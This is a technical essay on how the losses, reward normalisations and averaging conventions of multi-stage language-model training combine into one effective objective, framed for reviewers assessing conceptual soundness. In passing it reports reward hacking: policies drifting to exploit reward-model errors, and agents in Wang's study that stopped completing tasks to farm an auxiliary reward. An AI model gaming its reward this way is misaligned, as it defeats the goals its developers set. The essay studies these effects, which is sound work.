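# The combined objective of multi-stage language model training and how to reconstruct it

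## The stages of training and the reviewer's task

The combined objective of a language model is a single function that would summarise what all the stages of its training jointly reward. Developers train a modern language model in several stages, starting with a very large body of text and often ending with exercises that a program can mark. Each stage has its own loss (the number that the training algorithm reduces), data and stopping point. A developer can document every stage carefully without ever writing down the combined objective, and it is not obvious that a single such function exists. Whether it exists, and what it rewards, matters to anyone who has to judge whether the model's design is sound, whether or not they work for the developer.

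A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before token $t$. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in these terms. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation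 is the old one with that token added at the end. Only the choice of token is random, so all the randomness in a response comes from the policy. One can also treat the whole response as a single action, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) does, and this makes the stages easier to compare. Every stage changes the same policy, $\pi_\theta$, so it makes sense to ask for a combined objective.

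### The stages in their usual order

Pretraining comes first. The data is a huge and varied corpus $D$, and the loss scores the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to this loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The next stage starts from weights that encode grammar, facts and considerable skill, but the model does not yet reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention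 on plant varieties.

Midtraining keeps the next-token loss and changes the data. Late in pretraining, developers switch to documents selected for quality or subject, many of them synthetic (written by another model). Because the loss stays the same, the boundary between pretraining and midtraining is partly a matter of convention, and a reviewer who lists only the losses will miss that boundary. The next stage starts from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that is already biased towards whatever the developers selected.

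Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts with example responses. The loss is again the next-token loss, but computed only on the response tokens. The resulting model answers in the expected format. Liu and colleagues give several reasons why developers continue training after SFT. Good demonstrations are expensive to write, and a fixed set of them becomes outdated as users' preferences change. There is also often no single correct response to imitate for tone, politeness or harmlessness, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

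Preference optimization uses such comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback: a user asks who the president of South Africa is, one model replies "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check recent sources, and the user prefers the longer answer. The usual method is to fit a reward model, itself a language model with a single number as its output, so that the preferred response $y_w$ scores above the rejected one $y_l$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of the preference depends only on the difference between the scores:

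$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, because adding ten points to the reward for every possible answer to a prompt leaves the fit to the data unchanged. The comparison also does not record why the user preferred the second answer, which was correct, more cautious, and longer.

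With a reward in hand, the developer trains the policy to make the expected reward large:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of training prompts. Pursued without restraint, this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and the policy can drift towards responses that exploit its errors. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed checkpoint, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is typically the model that came out of SFT:

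$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, which the reference model gives with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 and the trained policy with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the policy from the reference is then about 0.33. In the other direction it is about 0.38, so the order of the distributions matters and KL divergence is not a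 distance in the ordinary sense. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. With either method, the next stage inherits a policy that favours the kind of response people preferred.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same expected-reward objective with a different source for $r$. The data is a set of problems. The model writes its own solutions, and a program checks whether the final answer matches the known one, the code passes its tests, or the response follows the required format. Yang and colleagues note that the reward typically comes only at the end, with zero for every step before it. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning therefore gets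 full reward, unless the developer adds a reward model that scores each step. Many developers run this stage with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt and whose actual objective differs slightly from the formula above. RLVR is often the last stage, in which case the model it produces is the one users get.

In some pipelines, on-policy distillation follows. The model in training, called the student, again generates the text it is trained on. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities at each token are from those of a second model, the teacher. There may be several teachers, each strong in one field. The student then picks up preferences from its teachers' training that do not appear in a record of the student's own training stages.

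Developers usually follow this order, but they can repeat stages, run them in parallel or leave some out. Lambert describes post-training, which covers everything after pretraining and midtraining, as a process of many stages that uses three methods: SFT, preference tuning and RLVR. Roughly, he says, SFT mostly teaches format and the basis of instruction-following, preference tuning mostly teaches style, and RLVR raises performance where answers can be checked. The openly published recipe for Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, broadly follows the same sequence.

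An earlier stage affects a later one in two ways. It always supplies the starting weights, and where the later objective has a KL penalty, it may also supply the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The formula for the objective shows the influence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but not that of the starting weights, which still matter a great deal in RL. The next-token loss averages over text that exists before the stage begins, whereas the expected reward averages over responses that the policy itself produces. A response that the policy never produces gets no reward, however good it would have been, so what RL can reinforce depends on what pretraining, midtraining and SFT made likely enough to sample.

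### Where safety sits among the stages

Usually none of these formulas makes the model safe on its own. Developers build safety into the data and rewards of several stages and leave the loss formulas unchanged.

A question about the dangerous dose of a common medicine may come up at several stages of training. For SFT, a developer may include an example answer that gives general advice and points to a poison line. For preference optimization, annotators may compare a blunt answer with a careful one. In a later RL stage, a grader may deduct points from a response that gives the dose to someone who sounds at risk. Yang and colleagues cite work of the last two kinds, namely reward models that Bai and collaborators trained on harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and rule-based rewards for behaviour in safety-critical settings. Language models that act as judges can also supply rewards, and they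 can apply a safety criterion as readily as any other.

So there is usually no single coefficient that shows a reviewer how much the developer valued safety. A reward model outputs one number per response. If its training data covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, their relative weight depends on the mix of comparisons and the annotators' instructions. In SFT, the weight on safety depends on how many of the examples concern it and how often the model is trained on them. To find the total, a reviewer has to add up contributions in different units, from stages that ran at different times.

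### What a reviewer has to judge

US bank supervisors call judging a model by its design a review of conceptual soundness. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (letter SR 26-2) describes their current approach. The Federal Reserve issued it on April 17, 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new guidance divides model validation into three parts. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened in the world, and ongoing monitoring checks for decline as conditions change. The review of conceptual soundness assesses and documents the model's design (the main modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgements and data selection) and how the developer built the model and tested it during development.

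For a traditional credit model this is demanding but well defined. There may be one dataset and one loss, and the reviewer can ask whether minimising that loss on that data serves the stated purpose. A language model has more of every item on the list. The modelling choices include a loss for each stage, the reward models and the value of $\beta$. Data selection covers trillions of tokens of pretraining text and a few thousand hand-written examples. The assumptions are, among others, that the Bradley–Terry model describes annotators reasonably well, that code which passes the tests is right, and, perhaps most importantly, that a later stage leaves intact what an earlier one taught. Construction means the order of the stages and when each one stopped. The guidance does not apply the list to language models in this way, but this version follows the agencies' list fairly closely.

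Some of the agencies' recommendations apply to language models with little change. They expect development to begin with a clear statement of purpose, which a reviewer can compare with the finished design. They ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the necessary expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. They accept that studying theoretical construction is not practical for every model, and mention interpretability measures and comparison with other models as alternatives. An outside reviewer of a language model is in much the same position as a bank that buys a product from a vendor. The agencies acknowledge that the vendor may withhold code, data or methodology, but they still consider it sound practice to understand the product's conceptual soundness and development data.

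SR 26-2 does not bind anyone who reviews a language model. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and in footnote 3 they exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is useful here as a worked example of how to review a design, but citing it as a rule that language models must meet would be a mistake.

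The agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to December 2, contains no such request. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* points out that a request would not have created new rules, since agencies use these requests to gather views before they decide whether to act.

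The list does contain the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4 announcing a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the term the OCC now uses for artificial intelligence, following an executive order. According to the framework (OCC, 2026), the April principles apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and the new document is more applicable to those that are. The framework mainly concerns how systems are used. Examiners may classify a system by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, so a simple program with authority to make payments can rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. On development and validation, which matter for design review, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports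 that certain model risk principles "may be instructive", with allowance for systems that are non-deterministic or change continuously. The framework, too, sets no requirements for banks. It gives modest support for borrowing the idea of conceptual soundness, but the reviewer still has to work out how to apply that idea to a model with six stages.

The reviewer then has three questions to answer. The first is whether a combined objective exists. If it does, the reviewer can assess one function, and if it does not, the reviewer has to assess the whole path of training. The second is how to reconstruct the objective, either from the developer's records or, where the developer withholds them, from the model's behaviour. The third is whether the order of the stages and the mixture weights (the share of the training data that comes from each source) matter as much as the losses. Loss formulas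 are the easiest part of a training run to publish, but if order and mixture matter as much, two developers could publish identical formulas and still have trained their models towards different goals.

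## The objective a training algorithm really optimizes

When a developer publishes the reward for a reinforcement learning stage, outsiders learn how a grader scores each response, but not the full objective. The objective also depends on how the training algorithm turns those scores into model updates, which determines how much a success on one prompt counts relative to a success on another.

The cleanest case is a reward that marks each response right or wrong. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms then climb an average over prompts:

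$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,h(p_\theta(x))\,\big], \qquad p_\theta(x) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model answers prompt $x$ correctly, and $h$ is an increasing function determined by how the algorithm weights its samples. Training documents rarely mention $h$ because nobody chooses it directly.

### From samples to an objective

The algorithms share one loop. They take a prompt, sample a group of $G$ responses from the current model, mark each as right ($R_i = 1$) or wrong ($R_i = 0$), and give each a number $Z_i$, its advantage. Then they move the model's weights in the direction

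$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} Z_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Plain REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, sets $Z_i = R_i$. Its average update weights each correct response's gradient, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, by the probability $\pi$ of sampling that response. The $\pi$ cancels, leaving the sum of $\nabla \pi$ over the correct responses, which is $\nabla p$. So $h(p) = p$, and the objective is the expected reward.

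Rejection sampling throws away the wrong responses and averages over the correct ones. There are about $pG$ of those, so dividing by their number instead of by $G$ multiplies the update by roughly $1/p$. The result, $\nabla p / p$, is the gradient of $\log p$.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean does not change the direction of the average update, but dividing by the standard deviation does. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so in a large group the update is approximately $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

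In each case the average update is $h'(p)\,\nabla p$. The slope $h'(p)$ is the weight that the objective puts on a small gain in $p$:

| Algorithm | $h(p)$ | Slope at $p=0.1$ | Slope at $p=0.5$ | Slope at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | about $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | about $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

A one-point gain counts equally on every prompt under REINFORCE, but under the logarithm it counts nine times as much on the hard prompt as on the easy one, so the logarithmic objective favours getting some answers right on every prompt. GRPO's objective gives less weight to gains on prompts of middling difficulty than to first successes on hard prompts or to removing the last failures on prompts the model nearly always gets right.

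Suppose an update raises the success probability on a hard prompt from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers it on a middling one from 0.5 to 0.38. The REINFORCE objective falls, while the other two rise. If the update makes the same gain on the hard prompt but instead lowers an easy one from 0.9 to 0.75, only the logarithmic objective rises. Easy prompts matter most to a safety reviewer, because they include dangerous requests that the model already refuses nine times in ten.

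How fast a prompt improves depends on both the slope and $\nabla p$, which also varies. If a single number controls $p$ through a logistic curve, $\nabla p$ equals $p(1-p)$, and GRPO's steps at the three prompts are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The middle prompt still moves fastest, but by a smaller ratio than under REINFORCE, where the steps are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 such prompts with realistic starting difficulties. Prompts with a success rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 received a modestly larger share of the total gradient under GRPO (17.0%) than under Dr. GRPO (14.3%), a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

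Group size matters too, since $\log p$ and $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ are limits for large groups. With eight responses per prompt, Davis and Recht's exact formulas give rejection sampling a slope of 5.7 at $p = 0.1$, not 10, and give GRPO slopes of about 2.3, 1.9 and 2.3. With two responses per prompt, GRPO's slope is 1 everywhere and its objective is the same as REINFORCE's. On very hard prompts, every response in most groups fails, and those groups produce no update. At a success rate of one in ten thousand, this happens to about 98.7% of groups even with 128 responses per prompt (*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

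### Whether the choice of h matters

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of $h$ matters much. With a single prompt, every increasing $h$ reaches its maximum at the same $p$. With many prompts, a flexible enough model trained to the global optimum puts all its probability on correct answers, so $p = 1$ on every prompt for any such $h$. They compare the dispute over algorithms to the one over log loss and hinge loss in classification, which usually give comparable classifiers. They see no reason to prefer any $h$ to plain $p$.

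The argument is sound, but it assumes that the model can satisfy every prompt at once and that training continues until it does. Some prompts conflict, and a model of limited capacity has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others, with $h$ determining the trade-off. If training stops early, the model keeps whatever improvements it made first, and the slopes influence which those are.

Suppose a model cannot tell legitimate requests, which it should answer, from dangerous ones, which it should refuse. Seventy percent of requests are legitimate and thirty percent are dangerous, and the model answers each with the same probability $q$. Its success rate is $q$ on legitimate requests and $1-q$ on dangerous ones. REINFORCE's objective, $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, and GRPO's large-group objective both peak at $q = 1$, so training on either pushes the model to answer everything. The logarithmic objective,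 $0.7\log q + 0.3\log(1-q)$, peaks at $q = 0.7$, where the model still refuses 30% of requests. The reward is identical in all three cases, and it is not obvious which outcome a developer should want.

Experiments also suggest that $h$ matters in runs of realistic length. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which averages over correct responses much as rejection sampling does and whose objective approaches $\log p$ as the group grows. On computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat an expected-reward method with 128. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GRPO and the expected-reward method peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook them at about 30 passes and ended higher. The models trained with the other two methods also lost variety, and with many attempts per problem they solved fewer problems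 than the model they started from. In larger runs with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four math benchmarks.

This does not make the logarithm the right choice in general. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats it as the principled objective, by analogy with supervised learning. Davis and Recht reply in effect that the analogy holds only when a prompt has one correct response. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies a family of objectives that runs from $p$ through $\log p$ to functions that are even steeper for hard prompts. Under a limited training budget, the best objective depends on the evaluation metric, how readily training improves performance on each prompt, and how noisy the updates are. The argument is theoretical, but it explains why no single $h$ should be best in every setting.

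### What GRPO does with a reference model

So far the objective has had no penalty for moving away from a reference model. With the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, asked whether GRPO, in its original form, arrives at the same place. They looked for stationary policies, those that a further round of training would leave unchanged, and found that these satisfy

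$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - \big(A(y) - \bar{A}\big)/\beta}$$

where $A(y)$ is the expected advantage of response $y$ and $\bar{A}$ is the average over the policy's own responses. The exponential has gone, because the penalty term in GRPO, although its designers meant it to estimate the usual KL divergence, has the gradient of the divergence taken in the opposite direction.

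With normalisation, the advantages in a group of two depend only on which response scored higher, so rewards of 10 and 9 have the same effect as rewards of 10 and 0. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation $s$ is equivalent to multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $s$. As the policy settles on one answer, $s$ shrinks, so the penalty weakens just when the policy has moved furthest.

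For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, and the reference model gives the better one with probability 0.1. The better answer's reward is only 0.01 higher, and $\beta = 0.04$, which was the default in a popular training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote. The usual objective raises the better answer's probability to about 0.12. By Vojnovic and Yun's formulas, GRPO raises it to 0.96 with groups of two and to more than 0.99 with very large groups. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a tiny difference in reward that the GRPO model has only a mild preference.

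Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keeps the KL penalty in its usual direction and follows the success probability from round to round. Assuming that each round reaches its exact optimum, the probability after round $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1}) + \varepsilon}}\right)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success probability and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Starting from 0.1 with a strong penalty, $\beta = 1$, the sequence runs 0.76, 0.53, 0.45 and stays near 0.45. Mroueh proves that any such resting point lies above $p_{\text{ref}}$, provided that $p_{\text{ref}}$ is neither 0 nor 1.

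Mroueh then trained a model of half a billion parameters on GSM8K with $\beta = 0.1$. Average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, and success barely changed on questions that the reference model never solved, as the theory predicts. But at that value of $\beta$, the recursion has a fixed point with a success rate close to 1 for almost any question that the reference model can solve at all, and the run ended far short of that. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical error. Whatever the cause, a gap this large is a reason not to rely on arguments about the global optimum.

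### Several rewards in one run

Developers often add rewards together, for instance one for a correct answer and a smaller one for format, length or safety. GRPO normalises the total, and this can undo the stated weights. Consider groups of four responses, with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.1 on safety. The last column shows what happens when the developer normalises each reward separately before applying the weights:

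| What varies within the group | Total rewards | GRPO advantages | Advantages with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Safety only | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |
| Both | 1.1, 1, 0.1, 0 | 1.09, 0.90, −0.90, −1.09 | 1.1, 0.9, −0.9, −1.1 |

GRPO preserves the ten-to-one ratio between the correctness and safety weights when both rewards vary within a group of responses, but when only safety varies, its weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 1. The effective weight of safety over a whole run therefore depends on how often the responses in a group are all correct or all incorrect. This frequency changes as the model improves and isn't listed in tables of reward weights.

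Here the distortion happens to help safety, but it can just as easily help something trivial. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when every response in a group is wrong, a wrong response can earn a positive advantage simply for being short. In a more drastic case, reported in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks and added a small reward for predicting their next observation. The agents became almost perfect at prediction and stopped completing tasks. Cutting the coefficient on the extra reward from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help, and task success ended at 0% or 1% in every run. In groups where every attempt failed, the extra reward supplied most of the variation, so dividing by the standard deviation cancelled its coefficient. When Wang removed only that division, success returned to the level of runs without the extra reward.

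In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose normalising each reward separately. They illustrate this with two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. Under GRPO, totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1, so a response that satisfies both criteria gets no more credit than one that satisfies only one. Under GDPO, it gets twice as much. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which preserves such ratios.

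However, this method also has a hidden weighting. In one of the paper's experiments, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Normalising the rewards separately gives both the same spread within a group, so a developer who relied on the wider range to make correctness count for more would lose that emphasis.

Even once the normalisation is fixed, the stated weights do not reliably control behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with GDPO, rewarding correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The model learned to stay within the limit at all three weights because this was much easier than solving the problems. Adding a condition to the reward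 function's code, so that only correct responses received the length reward, had a much larger effect than halving the weight. The overlong share rose from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO, while accuracy rose by 3.1 and 4.6 percentage points respectively.

It is less clear which normalisation developers should use. Liu and colleagues also tried dropping the division by the standard deviation, but their 1.5-billion-parameter model then never learned the required format on a tool-use task. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the total reward and changes only the divisor, so that a reward with a large numerical range cannot dominate the divisor. In the paper's example with three rewards, one accounts for 91.1% of the quantity that sets GRPO's divisor. CorrGRPO had the best average on coding benchmarks at all four model sizes, while GDPO clearly beat GRPO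 only at the largest, 7 billion parameters. When only one reward varies within a group, CorrGRPO's divisor is close to 1, so the update stays proportional to that reward's coefficient.

### Averages over tokens and responses

One more set of weights hides in the way a loss averages over text, and it affects SFT as well as RL. Writing $\ell_{i,t}$ for the loss on token $t$ of response $i$, and $|y_i|$ for the length of that response, the two common conventions are

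$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}}_{\text{average per response}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}}_{\text{average per token}}$$

Suppose an SFT batch holds equal numbers of 50-token refusals and 950-token full answers. The refusals carry half the weight if the developer averages the loss per response, but only 5% if the developer averages it per token. The weight differs tenfold even though the examples and the usual description of the loss are the same.

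In RL, the effect of the averaging convention depends on the sign of the advantage. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, so a wrong response with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long and 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. This favors longer responses among the wrong ones and shorter responses among the correct ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may explain part of the growth in response length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. It also found that several open implementations of PPO, an older RL algorithm, divide by length in the same way, although PPO's published objective does not.

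The size of the effect depends on the setting. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as minor in GRPO, where correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, and more serious in a related algorithm, GSPO. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model for which it clearly mattered. The model's longer responses list more of the objects in an image, but its shorter responses tended to score better early in training, so averaging per response pushed the model towards reporting too few objects.

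Averaging per token removes this bias but introduces another. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation* that it weights the groups of correct and incorrect responses in proportion to their average lengths. If correct responses average 500 tokens and incorrect ones 1,500, the push away from incorrect responses gets three times the relative weight it has under averaging per response. They compared the two methods on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. Averaging per response gave higher final accuracy than averaging per token in three of the four comparisons and lower accuracy in the fourth, with differences mostly of about one percentage point. Their own method, which averages per token separately within the correct and incorrect responses, beat both in three of the four comparisons.

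The choice therefore seems to affect accuracy only a little, but that evidence doesn't show how it affects the balance between refusals and answers. Developers often don't make the choice deliberately. As Huang and colleagues note, averaging per token is the default in verl, a common training library, so a developer who reports using GRPO may have trained with either convention.

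## When the stages add up to one objective

A reviewer who knows what each stage optimizes still has to work out what the stages optimize together. In the simplest case, the developer minimizes a weighted sum of the losses all at once. The combined objective can also be a product of tilts. Tilting a policy means multiplying each response's probability by the exponential of a scaled reward, then renormalizing so the probabilities add up to 1. When several stages tilt the policy in turn, their factors multiply, and the result is the same as one stage with a single reward. If neither description fits, the training is only a sequence of updates, and the reviewer has to trace all of them in order.

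### A sum on one line

An early sum of this kind comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the method PPO-ptx. In its final stage, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

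The first expectation is the expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The second is the negative of the pretraining loss, weighted by $\gamma$. OpenAI added this second term because RL alone had made the model worse on some public language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The term greatly reduced these declines, and labelers rated the model's responses about as highly as before.

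This formula draws on the comparisons behind $r$, the demonstrations behind $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and the pretraining text $D$, but it is the objective of the last stage only. SFT had already run for 16 passes through the demonstrations. The loss on held-out examples got worse after the first pass, but Ouyang and colleagues continued because longer training improved both the reward model's scores and the human ratings. The formula reflects this earlier training only through $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. It also doesn't show that labelers put helpfulness first in the training comparisons but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

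More recent methods also add an SFT loss to an RL loss. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes HPT, which adjusts the weights on the two losses during training according to the model's current performance, and SRFT, which weights some of its terms by entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. Each of these objectives can also be written as a single formula, but the coefficients change as the model changes, so the developer is not maximising one fixed function.

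Training on the same losses one after another generally does not minimise their sum. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved this for a DPO stage followed by an SFT stage, in a simplified model with fixed features and one trainable layer. They showed that for some datasets, the final model's weighted loss $\lambda f_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}$ stays above its minimum by an amount that does not shrink however long the stages run, for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. One of their remedies is to choose the loss at random at each step, using DPO with probability $\lambda$ and SFT otherwise. The average update is then the same as an update on the weighted sum.

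### The optimum of a single stage

Tilts come from the objective introduced earlier, expected reward minus a KL penalty. Its optimum has an exact formula. For a single prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation, the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}$$

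The numerator on the right would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $Z\pi^*$ for the numerator turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The tilted policy $\pi^*$ is therefore the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

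The relative odds of two responses are easier to interpret than the formula as a whole, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\, e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference model as a prior and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence. In their view, the penalty guards against a faulty reward and also preserves the variety of the model's responses. Without the penalty, even a perfect reward gives an optimum that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, often a single one.

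### Chaining two stages

Now suppose that a base policy $\pi_0$ goes through two such stages, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and penalty coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. Each stage reaches its optimum, and the second uses the result of the first as its reference. Then

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta_1}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta_2} \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right)$$

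where $\propto$ means "equal after renormalising". The constant from the first stage is the same for every response to the prompt, so it drops out. A single stage that maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{r_1}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

would produce exactly the same policy. Here, then, a combined objective exists. The order of the two stages is irrelevant, since it makes no difference which term comes first in a sum.

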